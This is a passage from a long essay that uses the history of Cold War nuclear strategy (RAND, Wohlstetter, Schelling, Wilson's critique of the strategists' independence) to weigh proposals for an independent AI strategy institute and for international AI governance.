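Arms control is another precedent. Panda and McKeon complain that people who write about AI often confuse IAEA inspections, which look for cheating inside a country's civilian programme, with the checks that rival states carry out on each other's weapons under a treaty. Those checks can be very intrusive, as they were under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, like the stations that listen for nuclear tests. Baker (2023), whose study Hatz summarises, thinks rivals could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones. To do so, they would have to focus on what they can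 check, chiefly chips, and develop the technical methods in advance.

Baker is therefore drawing on nuclear history, though on a later period than RAND's great years. The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Sastry and colleagues (2024), again by Hatz's account, note that chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect, and that someone could get round any hardware control by publishing a finished model. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI. They want technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

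### Several bodies and a common vocabulary

Klein and Patrick think no single organisation could do all this. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for "superintelligence", and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. Within a year, Klein and Patrick write, the search for one institution had faded. They expect a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge. Climate policy works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks and groups of cities each doing part of the job. For AI they distinguish four jobs: establishing the scientific facts, setting standards, sharing the benefits and keeping the peace. A small group of like-minded states might manage one of these quickly, while another might need nearly every government.

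Their forecast has held up. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, describes a rapid increase in international AI bodies with partly overlapping roles. It is unclear whether these bodies control anything. Participants in the Washington roundtable thought no international mechanism for governing AI existed, although the same Federation of American Scientists report mentions the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Klein and Patrick admit that a regime complex can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that dissatisfied governments can seek a friendlier forum. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), many of the trade-offs between one body and several depend on how well governments would design the central one.

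Someone who shares Wallsten's view can reply that a dozen linked bodies need common concepts even more than one body does. Klein and Patrick partly concede this. They want countries to negotiate shared principles from the outset, and they call a common understanding of the science a precondition for cooperation. Speakers at the roundtable also described a "translation problem" between policymakers, who often don't know what current models can do, and AI developers, who often don't know how nuclear crises unfold. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes*, written after a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with people from nuclear policy, calls for the two groups to build a shared literacy.

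Hatz's review contains better evidence for the reply. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would be. Strategists could help with the conceptual part of this. But the superpowers also had to be actually vulnerable to each other, and no institute could have arranged that.

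The reply therefore succeeds for agreements between rivals, where each government has to reason about what the other might do. It is much weaker for safety standards. Aviation officials can agree on what a pilot must know to get a licence without any theory of their rivals' intentions. The reply also does not show that the concepts have to come from a single institute. Klein and Patrick would begin with an intergovernmental panel that reports on what AI can do. That would help, but someone else would still have to work out how rivals with AI might behave.

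### How nuclear technology looked in 1946

The critics compare today's AI with nuclear technology after decades of treaties, inspections and argument. Nuclear technology looked much less clear-cut in 1946. The IAEA was not founded until eleven years later, and nobody had a tested way of letting a country build reactors while making sure it built no bombs. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work, which suggests its planners did not trust inspectors to keep peaceful and military work apart. In another work Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that between 1944 and 1951 serious people considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. So the fact that AI is hard to define now is weak evidence that it will stay that way.

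When governments did agree to nuclear inspections, inspectors had scarce fissile material to count, whereas AI inspectors would have only chips. A more important difference for an institution like RAND is that the American government owned every atomic bomb in the world in 1946 and could decide who worked on them, who learned about them and whose advice to take. No government has that control over AI.

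## The case that the nuclear experts were never independent

Wallsten wants to rebuild RAND, and his critics doubt that anything like RAND would suit AI. Neither side looks hard at whether the Cold War experts gave governments independent advice. Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in *Strange Stability* (2025) that they did not. He says the scientists who claimed to restrain the arms race worked for the organisations running it, and that their central idea served those organisations well. If he is right, copying their institutions for AI could do harm, because the new institutions would supply respectable reasons for building more of the technology they were meant to restrain.

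### An idea borrowed from economics

The idea is "strategic stability", which Wilson uses to mean something close to crisis stability. He describes the standard history in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). Strategists supposedly discovered stability by following the logic of the weapons, then advised governments to put missiles in hardened silos and submarines.

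Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, thinks strategists gave their advice before they had the theory used to justify it. In September 1956, Wohlstetter and two RAND colleagues wrote a report on protecting America's power to strike back. Schelling's paper introducing the idea of stability came in April 1958. Wilson traces Schelling's method to the Keynesian models of national income that Schelling had built as a young man. Keynesian economists call an equilibrium stable if the economy drifts back to it after a disturbance, and unstable if a small fall in spending feeds on itself. Schelling asked the same question about two frightened governments. According to Wilson, other strategists soon adopted the term because it gave them a rationale for deployments they already preferred.

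The nuclear experts did not all mean the same thing by "stability". Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, came from cybernetics, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback. Wilson explained in a talk at CISAC that Wiesner wanted arms control to keep correcting the arms race over the long term, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. C. W. Sherwin, a physicist, had written in 1956 of a "truly stable state" in which your own cities and forces are safe while the enemy's are exposed, which is nearly the opposite of what Kahn had in mind.

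Wilson's more damaging claim is that, although the word could support many policies, its users always asked for more research and development to make better weapons. He calls them "R&D elites" and says they represented powerful institutions, including successful weapons contractors. They also worked hard to discredit disarmament, arguing that nobody could verify it and that the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. Wilson remarks that this argument was very convenient for the military research organisations behind them.

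The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because people often work out the general reason for a policy after adopting it. Unlike the case for protecting American bombers, the idea of stability also implied that the United States had an interest in the safety of Soviet weapons, and no contractor had an obvious need for that conclusion.

"Always" also goes too far. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, November 2026) used the idea of stability to argue against a weapons programme, President Trump's planned missile shield. In *Understanding Schellings Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), the historian Francis Gavin says the talks limiting American and Soviet missiles can be traced to Schelling's ideas. Gavin also gives Wilson some support, saying that when he asked people what stability meant, they looked at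 him as if he were crazy.

These examples don't refute Wilson's narrower claim that an expert could oppose putting a weapon into service and still defend the research on it. Nathan Matias (2026), who studies technology and society at Cornell, quotes Wilson's phrase for this, the "doctrine of development without deployment", in an essay on the book with the same title. Wilson's most disputed example is about two physicists who seemed to oppose a weapon outright.

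### Bethe, Garwin and the missile shield

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. Richard Garwin, of IBM, had designed the first hydrogen bomb device. In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a network of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to stop a small missile attack. The following March, Bethe and Garwin explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could get past such a system, for instance by using decoys or by exploding a warhead high in the atmosphere to blind the radars.

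By then Sentinel was also unpopular because of its proposed sites. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, eight of the first ten areas the Army surveyed were near major cities. The proposed Seattle site was inside the city limits, and Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics, wrote to Bethe about it. President Nixon replaced Sentinel in 1969 with Safeguard, which was supposed to protect missile silos, and in 1972 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences. Bethe and Garwin became models of the insider who tells the public the truth.

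Wilson gives a different account. According to Matias's summary, the two physicists submitted a draft supporting the system, and the magazine's editors turned the draft into an article opposing it through what Wilson calls "assertive hand-holding". The later scientists who followed the two men's example did not know that both had contracts with weapons makers. *Hans Bethe, Nuclear Model* (2018), the abstract of a Harvard scholar's conference paper, describes Bethe as "a highly paid consultant" to the companies designing the missile defence, and says he also worked on ways to defeat such defences.

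Publishers Weekly's admiring review, *Strange Stability* (2025), summarises Wilson's view that these experts criticised policies on technical grounds that also supported more money for their own research. For example, the criticism that decoys can fool an interceptor is also a reason to fund research on telling decoys from warheads.

When Wilson set out the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, four people replied: Garwin's son Tom, von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin and the historian Barton Bernstein. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) goes through the documents and says Wilson reported that the President's science advisers found "valid arguments" in 1960 concerning Nike-Zeus, an earlier interceptor, when they wrote only that there "may be" some. He also says Wilson quoted a 1965 panel's recommendations without its warning that deploying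 a missile defence might leave the United States worse off in the long term. He sees no firm evidence that Garwin consulted for any defence contractor outside IBM after 1952.

If Bernstein is right about that, the charge of taking contractors' money applies to Bethe and not to Garwin. Bernstein's other evidence for Garwin's openness is weaker. In July 1969 Garwin wrote to every US senator that he had "contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." But this was sixteen months after the article appeared, and the sentence is about technical work, not pay.

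The 1965 report fits both accounts. The panel doubted that the country should deploy a missile defence and recommended more research, as Wilson says such advisers did. Bernstein suspects a compromise in which uneasy members gave the defence's supporters as little as they could. He also notes that Bethe and Garwin wrote of reducing a defence's effectiveness, while *Scientific American* advertised their article as being about nullifying any system yet imagined. He makes this point in their favour, because their wording allowed them to support a light system honestly, but it also suggests that the magazine made them look more opposed than they were.

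Letters and drafts might settle the matter, but the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies online. Until other historians can read them, Bethe's consulting is better supported than Wilson's suggestion that the two men "seem to have calculated" how to oppose the Pentagon and stay insiders.

### Values inside the calculations

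Earlier critics worried more about how the strategists reasoned than about who paid them. P. M. S. Blackett, whose wartime colleagues had corrected the depth-charge settings, published a critique of Western defence thinking in 1961. His wartime advice had been easy to test, because Coastal Command could change the settings and count the submarines sunk, but nobody could test a forecast about nuclear war that way.

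Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who had turned to peace research, made a related argument in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). To find the best choice under risk, an analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. An insurer can do this for house fires because thousands of houses burn. But there is no record of nuclear wars from which to estimate a probability, and no agreed value for the loss of a country. The analyst has to supply both numbers, so the answer depends on the analyst's fears and preferences even though it looks like a finding. Rapoport also complained that strategists took the enemy's hostility as given, which kept them from asking how it might change.

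This objection is stronger against Kahn, who filled his work with estimates, than against Schelling, who argued mostly without them. RAND's analysts did vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changed, which helps when the facts are uncertain but can't establish how many deaths a policy would justify.

In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green extended the criticism, arguing that deterrence theorists presented political commitments as technical results. One of his main targets was Kahn, whose *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table that pairs American deaths, from two million to 160 million, with the time the economy would need to recover, from one year to a hundred. Judging a war by economic recovery is a moral choice, but readers can easily miss that when they see it in a table.

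Green also objected to what the analysts left out. Analysts may compare ten ways of protecting bombers and correctly identify the cheapest, but they can't recommend disarmament if it isn't among the ten. This seems the most durable of the older criticisms, because it holds even when every number in their study is right. It also doesn't require the analysts to be corrupt, because the sponsor can decide which options are worth comparing.

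In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick doubted that the studies mattered much. He followed American foreign policy intellectuals from the diplomat George Kennan to Henry Kissinger, including the analysts at RAND, and found that they mostly provided a rationale for policies that politicians had adopted for political reasons. The ones with real influence, such as Kissinger, understood politics and power. On this view, a new RAND would help a government explain its decisions better but would do little to change them.

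### Paid, mistaken or ignored

People who distrust the nuclear experts tend to treat three claims as one: that interested parties paid the experts, that the experts' ideas were wrong, and that those ideas had no effect. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Financial dependence is the easiest part of the case to establish, since RAND got most of its money from the Air Force. In 1967 a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote of "nominally independent research institutes" that could not survive long without government contracts. It is harder to show that the money changed the advice, and some of the advice went against the funder's wishes. RAND reached findings that displeased the Air Force, and Primack and von Hippel report that scientific advisers successfully opposed Nike-Zeus and its successor, Nike-X, inside the government before Sentinel existed.

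Bethe also supported a ban on nuclear tests, which would have restricted the development of weapons as well as their use. His support weakens the claim that such men always wanted more research. However, the treaty the United States signed in 1963 allowed underground tests, so the weapons laboratories lost less than they would have under a complete ban.

An adviser influenced by money may still be right. Anyone can check each step of Kahn's argument about vulnerable bombers without a contract or a clearance. It also matters little that strategists took their concepts from other subjects. Wilson has traced the word "deterrence" to criminology, but the word's origin has no bearing on whether the threat of retaliation works. Sherwin's odd definition of "stability" shows that strategists used the word loosely, which is a good reason to ask what a writer means by it, but it does not refute Kahn.

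Funding from interested parties probably does more damage to the choice of questions, as Green's argument suggests. When arms controllers said that nobody could verify disarmament, the people best equipped to test the claim had little reason to try. Some of the work on verification came later, from scientists working partly outside government. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), a first-hand account by three physicists, includes a photograph of the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov with the American Thomas Cochran in Kazakhstan in 1986. An American environmental charity organised their project, which put seismic instruments near the Soviet test site to show that each country could check a test ban. But detecting explosions is much easier than proving that a country has hidden no bombs, so the arms controllers may have been right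 about complete disarmament.

The critics disagree about how much effect the strategists' ideas had. The New York Review's writer suspected that theories of coercion and graduated escalation had helped draw the United States into Vietnam, which can't be true if Kuklick is right that the theories were mostly decoration. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), thought that RAND had taught a generation of leaders how to think about the bomb. Wilson's argument also requires the ideas to have had some effect. He says that talk of stability helped push disarmament out of the debate, which it could hardly have done if nobody in power had noticed it.

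Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* suggests how experts could matter even when officials ignored their advice. Officials publicly misrepresented the confidential advice they had received about whether Sentinel, and later Safeguard, would work. They evidently wanted the experts' approval enough to claim it without having it. Kuklick would expect this, and secrecy made it possible because the public could not read the advice.

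### The same suspicion applied to AI

Wilson told the Harvard Gazette that he had a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential R&D elites. Matias takes this further in his August 2026 essay. He lists features of Wilson's story that he recognises in debates about AI, including technologists who say that only more development of dangerous systems can protect society, and scientists who advise governments while keeping quiet about their industry consulting. He calls the list a bingo card. It is a guide to where to look for similar cases, but he names no AI scientist who has done what Wilson says Bethe did.

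His argument about words is more substantial. He thinks "safety" and "alignment" may be to AI what "stability" was to nuclear weapons, terms that can mean whatever the speaker needs, and that the companies defining them can steer public policy. Wallsten also complains that "AI safety" is vague but thinks good scholars could clear up the confusion, while Matias thinks the vagueness benefits somebody. If Matias is right, it matters who employs the scholars, and Wallsten would have the AI companies provide most of the money.

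Wallsten's safeguards against donor influence partly address this worry. But an endowment does not stop a scholar from consulting privately for an AI company, the kind of arrangement Wilson objects to in Bethe's case. The institute would also need rules on outside income, which would be harder to enforce for visitors, who would keep their university posts, than for permanent staff.

The Anthropic Institute is openly part of Anthropic, so the concealment that Wilson describes does not apply, but its in-house strategists still have a stake in the company. Anthropic's claim to privileged information is probably true, and it is also a reason to let the company keep building.

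Matias wants people in universities, auditing firms, nonprofits and government to have secure jobs testing AI, as others test medicines and cars. He admits that this is also an argument about money, and that scientists like him would benefit. Almost everybody who knows the subject gains something, so asking who gains from a claim can help readers decide whom to check but not who is right.

Testing would also leave the strategists largely unchecked. Matias cites a naval officer, Michael Axel, who argued in a review of Wilson's book that physicists became so influential because countries rarely use nuclear weapons, which left officials dependent on the experts' forecasts. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is used every day, and outsiders can measure many of its harms. But no audit can show how China would respond if an American company came close to building AGI. Governments still depend on forecasts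 for questions like that, and the best available check is a rival analyst with a different source of funding.

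## Where the main nuclear ideas came from

Wallsten's case for a single institute depends on the historical claim that nuclear strategy came mainly from RAND and spread from there. The table gives a rough test of this claim by showing where each of the main ideas first appeared, who paid the people who had them, and whether those people needed secret information. It simplifies, because ideas can rarely be dated exactly and several of these people had more than one employer.

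| Date | Idea | Who | Where they worked | Who paid | Secret information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Game theory | von Neumann and Morgenstern | Institute for Advanced Study; Princeton | Their institutions | None |
| 1944–46 | Deterrence by retaliation | Jeffries committee; Viner; Brodie | Manhattan Project; Chicago; Yale | US government; universities and foundations | Only the committee had it |
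| 1950 | Prisoner's dilemma | Flood and Dresher | RAND | Air Force | None |
| 1951–54 | Vulnerable bombers and the second-strike force | Wohlstetter and colleagues | RAND | Air Force | Essential |
| 1954 | Credibility of threats | Kaufmann | Princeton | University and foundations | None |
| 1956 | Conflict as bargaining | Schelling | Yale | University | None |
| 1958 | Mutual fear of surprise attack | Schelling | Yale and RAND | University and Air Force | He read RAND's secret studies |
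| 1960–61 | Arms control | Schelling, Halperin and others | Harvard, MIT, RAND and elsewhere | Chiefly foundations | None in the published work |

RAND produced two of these ideas largely by itself and contributed to two more. But some of the ideas mattered far more than others, so the count is a poor measure of RAND's influence.

### Deterrence before RAND

The idea of deterring a nuclear attack is slightly older than the bomb. In September 1944 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under Zay Jeffries, including the physicist Enrico Fermi, wrote that fear of retaliation might "paralyze the aggressor", though they thought this a very uncertain hope. Wohlstetter discussed their report in a 1968 letter to the British historian Michael Howard, which appears in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009). He found two contradictory pictures of nuclear war in the report, a contradiction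 the scientists seem not to have noticed. In one, each side destroys the other's cities, so striking first gains very little. In the other, two men with machine guns face each other in a room a hundred feet square, and whoever shoots first walks away unhurt.

In a paper he read on 16 November 1945, the economist Jacob Viner asked what difference it would make whether one country lost its cities at nine in the morning and the other at noon, or the other way round. Brodie made the same point in terms of hours and days, and in *The Absolute Weapon* he credited Viner with suggesting it first. Zellen records that Brodie's own paper of that autumn was Memorandum No. 18 of the Yale Institute of International Studies.

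General Arnold, who had just founded Project RAND, reached a similar view without its help. Early in 1946 he wrote that America's first defence was "the ability to retaliate even after receiving the hardest blow". Within about eighteen months, some physicists, an economist, a naval historian and a general had all arrived at some version of deterrence. They did not do so entirely independently, because Viner took his facts from the physicists and Brodie borrowed from Viner. But the idea would very likely have appeared without Brodie, and even more likely without RAND.

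According to Wohlstetter's letter, nearly all of them also thought of the bomb as a weapon for destroying cities, so they hardly considered an attack on the bombs and bombers themselves. Viner gave the possibility one sentence, saying that no country would be foolish enough to concentrate its bombs in a few places. Brodie knew that some scientists were arguing privately that nuclear weapons could knock out launching sites, but he doubted it because thousands of tons of Allied bombs had failed to silence the German V-1 and V-2 sites. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought that an attacker might escape retaliation if it had the equivalent of 300,000 bombs, enough to do to every square mile of the United States what had been done to Hiroshima.

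### What RAND added

Game theory also began outside RAND. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, before RAND existed. Field (2014) points out in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that the book does not contain the prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised it in 1950, and Albert Tucker of Princeton then gave it its name and the story about prisoners. The work did not depend on secret information, and John Nash was developing the general theory of such games at Princeton at the same time, so somebody would probably have found this simple example within a few years anyway.

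RAND has a much stronger claim to the idea that the bomber force was vulnerable. Wohlstetter's team had preliminary results by early 1952, gave the Air Force a summary in March 1953 and finished the full report in 1954. The work required details of the Air Force's actual bases, plans and warning times. When Howard's paper presented this work as a development of Brodie's ideas, Wohlstetter objected that he had not known the early essays of Brodie and Viner, that his findings owed "substantially nothing" to them, and that his team had reached the opposite conclusion.

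The contents of the two works support Wohlstetter, although he was defending his own originality fifteen years after the event. Brodie's 1946 chapters treat damage to the retaliatory force as a side effect of an attack on cities, while the RAND team studied attacks aimed at the force itself. Still, it is a little surprising that none of Brodie's thinking reached the study, since he had joined RAND by the time it began.

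Many other people could have found this out. The Navy had a strong motive in 1949, when it was fighting the Air Force over money for the B-36 bomber. Naval officers told Congress that the bombers would not get through and would do little harm if they did. One said that a man could stand unprotected at one end of a runway at Washington National Airport while an atomic bomb exploded at the other end, and not be seriously harmed. According to Wohlstetter, the Navy never raised the far better argument that the Soviets might destroy the bombers on the ground. Analysts for the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, had operational data but also missed the problem. So did the scientists who joined government studies of air defence, because they concentrated on protecting cities.

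This is good evidence that the discovery was difficult and took more than clearances and a motive. It is weaker evidence of RAND's value as an institution, because RAND's own analysts had also missed it. In his letter Wohlstetter praises RAND's large studies of bombing and air defence, but says that on deterrence they suffered from "exactly the same tunnel vision" as the military's plans. The analysts who wrote those studies had the same sponsor, the same freedom and much the same mix of training as his own team, so what RAND provided made the discovery possible but did not guarantee it.

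Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, names two further influences on Wohlstetter. One was game theory, which was spreading through RAND and encouraged him to consider what the enemy would do. The other was his wife, Roberta Wohlstetter, whose research on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor made him alert to surprise attacks. RAND had hired both of them, but no sponsor could have planned that combination. Szalai also reports that several earlier studies had dealt with the vulnerability of bombers. None had examined how to build a force that could still do unacceptable damage after a Soviet attack, and RAND contributed this narrower question.

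### Princeton, Yale and Harvard

The next idea, that a deterrent threat must be credible, came from a university and required no secret information. In January 1954 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced in a speech that the United States would rely on its capacity for massive retaliation. Princeton published Kaufmann's reply, *The Requirements of Deterrence*, that November. His objection was such an obvious response to the speech that others would surely have made it if he had not.

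Kaufmann worked at Princeton's Center of International Studies, which some of the Yale institute's scholars had set up in 1951 after falling out with Yale's president. The two main university contributions of the first ten years, Brodie's on deterrence and Kaufmann's on credibility, therefore came from largely the same group of scholars at two universities. If a group that small mattered so much, the number of institutions may matter less than where a few people happened to work.

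Schelling is the hardest to assign to one employer. He had negotiated with European governments over Marshall Plan aid and payments, and *Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) traces his view of war as a violent form of bargaining to that experience. He then spent five years at Yale, where he wrote his first essay on bargaining. He joined a RAND discussion group on the East Coast in 1956, spent the summer of 1957 at RAND and returned for all of 1958–59, which he considered the most productive year of his career. By 1960 he was at Harvard.

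Schelling's work on surprise attack depended on RAND far more than his work on bargaining did. Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, describes it as combining RAND's research on the prisoner's dilemma with Wohlstetter's findings about American air bases. The result was the argument for crisis stability, including the conclusion that exposed Soviet bombers endangered the United States too. Wohlstetter says that Schelling had read some or all of the secret reports as a consultant or staff member. An economist who had never been to RAND might have worked out the logic, but he would have had less reason to think it described real air forces.

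Schelling also drew on sources outside RAND. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) singles out C. W. Sherwin's May 1956 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as an excellent example of theory, and mentions a paper by Warren Amster on which Sherwin drew. He adds that theory prompted by military problems may never appear in public. A list of ideas made from open sources may therefore leave out work done at RAND, in weapons companies or inside the armed services.

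The same book gives a less flattering account of the field than Wallsten does. Deterrence had been national strategy for a dozen years, but Schelling thought its concepts were still vague and its theory inelegant. He complained that nothing written on deterrence compared with the scientific literature on inflation, Asiatic flu or smog. He thought this was partly because the military profession had no academic counterpart. The service academies mainly taught undergraduates, and the war colleges had no permanent research faculty. In the universities, only a few historians and political scientists worked on strategy, with about as much support as one might expect for the study of antitrust law. He welcomed RAND but saw it as evidence of how much the country needed such work.

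Arms control in its modern sense, meaning agreements that make war less likely whether or not they reduce the number of weapons, was the most collective of the ideas. In the summer of 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gathered specialists near Boston to study it, and that autumn its journal, *Daedalus*, devoted an issue to the subject. Donald Brennan, a mathematician from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, was the guest editor, and contributors included Schelling, Kahn and Wiesner. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist at Harvard, published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961 with the Twentieth Century Fund, a private foundation. People from RAND took part, but the field was by then large enough to do this work without RAND organising it.

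### How people and drafts moved

Schelling's tribute to Brodie names eight places where the leading figures of the new profession worked: RAND, Yale, Princeton, Harvard, MIT, the Stanford Research Institute, the Army's Operations Research Office and Lincoln Laboratory. The list shows that the profession was spread out, but not how much each place contributed, so it doesn't contradict Wallsten's claim that the field had essentially one source. A place can employ clever people without originating ideas that others use. None of the ideas in the table first appeared at the Stanford Research Institute or the Operations Research Office.

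Credit is even harder to divide because people moved between institutions. After his move to RAND, Brodie wrote *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), which brought together many concepts his colleagues there had developed. Before Kaufmann moved from Princeton to RAND, he had argued about credibility from public statements. Around 1960, he analysed how actual military forces would operate, and Wohlstetter thought him the only traditionally trained political scientist to have done so successfully. Kahn published his best-known idea, the ladder of escalation from a minor crisis to all-out war, in 1965, after he had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, but Wallsten includes it in the vocabulary that came from RAND and its associates.

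Drafts circulated even more easily. Brodie and Schelling commented candidly on each other's manuscripts in what Brodie called a "rugged friendship", according to Military Strategy Magazine. RAND also reissued some of its internal papers for outsiders. Brodie (1957) notes in *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* that the paper is almost identical to a RAND research memorandum, apart from some missing footnotes, and that the Royal Canadian Air Force's staff college will print it in its journal. Schelling's essay on surprise attack and disarmament appeared in a Princeton University Press book in 1959, and within months the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the British journal *Survival* had published shorter versions.

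RAND gave the 1953 summary of the bomber study a special classification and left it out of its index of publications because the findings were awkward for the Air Force, Szalai reports. But professors who consulted for RAND could read such papers, as Morgenstern did while he held a post at Princeton. This supports a weaker version of Wallsten's claim. RAND did not originate most of the ideas, but it was the one place where university strategists could learn what the Air Force knew about itself and then write when they went home. Ideas also moved the other way, since much of the first draft of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) was a top secret government report, according to Jervis.

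### Britain, France and the Soviet Union

Other countries also had to think about nuclear weapons, but none had an institution like RAND. If they produced the same ideas, RAND was not necessary; otherwise it may have been, although these countries differed from the United States in many other ways.

Britain had the best chance of doing without an institution like RAND. It tested its own bomb in 1952, and Blackett and his wartime colleagues had pioneered the methods that RAND went on to develop. During the war Blackett had listed some twenty variables that decided how well aircraft did against submarines, and had called it "clearly absurd" to try to work out the answer without data. Wohlstetter complained that Blackett later judged the nuclear balance without access to American data, and wrongly supposed that the Americans kept short-range fighter-bombers in the air all the time. Wohlstetter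 was a hostile critic, but Blackett's case comes close to a controlled comparison, because the same man used the same kind of reasoning with secret information and then without it.

Britain's main institution was the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, founded in 1958. In a tribute to Howard, the institute counts him among its founders, and the British Academy credits him with putting the study of war in Britain on a new footing almost single-handedly. The institute worked more as a meeting place than as a research organisation. The programme of its *10th annual conference* (1968) lists papers by Howard and Hedley Bull, who had written a book on arms control for the institute in 1961. It also lists Brodie, Schelling and several other Americans. Howard's paper there provoked Wohlstetter's letter.

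British writers contributed history, criticism and, in Bull's case, a theory of arms control as good as the American ones, but no British civilian published anything like the bomber study. The British could read American work as soon as it came out, so they had less reason to repeat it, and officials may have studied the safety of Britain's own bombers in secret. These explanations are simpler than supposing that a country needs a RAND to produce such a study, though that is possible. British and American vocabulary did differ. Schelling recalls that John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament, visited Harvard and admitted that he had not understood that common interests could be part of a conflict's structure until he read *The Strategy of Conflict*.

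In France the theorists were generals. Pierre Gallois argued that even a small nuclear force could deter a great power, and that the spread of nuclear weapons would therefore make the world more stable. Wohlstetter thought Viner had made the argument first, in 1945, and in some ways better. He also thought it wrong, because it assumed that a small force would survive an attack. André Beaufre, who wrote *An Introduction to Strategy*, drew on an older tradition. *The Legacy of Liddell Hart* (Holden Reid, 2014) shows how much Beaufre and Howard owed to their friendship with Basil Liddell Hart, the British military writer. Influence did not always flow out of America, and a lecture at King's College London considers how far Brodie and Kissinger were Liddell Hart's disciples.

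The French case shows that people could reach a theory of deterrence without anything like RAND. It also suggests that a theorist outside the American system could easily get the facts wrong. The sociologist Raymond Aron, one of the best-informed civilians in Europe, wrote that American B-47 bombers used three or four hundred bases, but Wohlstetter says this was only a rumour. France was also looking for reasons to build its own bomb, and Gallois's conclusion suited that policy, so his failure to worry about vulnerability may owe as much to politics as to a lack of data.

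In the Soviet Union the armed forces kept nuclear strategy to themselves, and the best-known Soviet book on it, *Military Strategy* (1962), was written by a team of officers under Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky. Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov wrote in 1955 that Soviet forces must be ready to forestall an enemy's surprise attack by striking first. Wohlstetter's team recommended bombers that could survive an attack, which left less need to strike first. Wohlstetter wrote in a letter that the Soviet bomber force was at that time even more concentrated and exposed than the American one.

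The evidence does not settle whether officers need civilians to ask them awkward questions, because it fits other explanations equally well. The Soviet Union was poorer and had fewer bombers, and its press could not have published a Soviet counterpart to Brodie even if one existed. The US Air Force also left its bombers exposed until 1953, despite having civilians all around it. Most Soviet planning remained secret, so the absence of published ideas is poor evidence that nobody had them.

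### Whether the ideas would have come anyway

As Wallsten admits, nobody can test whether these ideas would have emerged without RAND, but the likely answer varies by idea. When several people reach an idea at about the same time, it probably did not depend on any one of them. Deterrence clearly fits this pattern, and credibility and the prisoner's dilemma probably do too. Arms control also fits, since Bull and the Harvard group worked it out in the same few years.

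The vulnerability of the bomber force is the exception. In 1944 the physicists had imagined two gunmen in a small room, so the logic was available, but it took about eight years for anyone to apply it to real air bases. Wohlstetter was "rather skeptical" that reasoning alone would have led to the concepts. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but well-informed people did overlook the problem, which supports his view.

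Even without RAND, the problem probably would not have stayed hidden for long. Sherwin was already writing in 1956 about whose forces were safe and whose were exposed, though RAND had briefed many officers by then and he may have got the idea from those briefings. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, anyone could see that missiles might arrive with almost no warning. RAND may therefore have brought the discovery forward by about five years.

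Five years mattered a good deal in this case. When Wohlstetter finished the study, he knew it had "no more than seven years or so to run", because ballistic missiles would then make its advice on warning and alerts inadequate. If the Air Force had learned of the danger only in 1958, it would have had little time to protect its bombers before missiles changed the problem.

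## Two RAND studies, one that failed and one that worked

Wohlstetter's team found a danger to American bombers that RAND's earlier studies had missed. A comparison with RAND's first large bombing study makes it clearer what helped the team. Edwin Paxson led that study in the late 1940s, and Air Force planners found it of little use.

### Paxson's bombing study

Paxson wanted to find the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union. He drew on other people's work on targets, morale, aircraft design and future weapons. According to an essay in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), he called the result a systems analysis to distinguish it from the narrower wartime studies. Blackett's team had asked how deep a depth charge should explode, with aircraft and submarines that already existed, while Paxson was comparing whole bomber forces that nobody had built.

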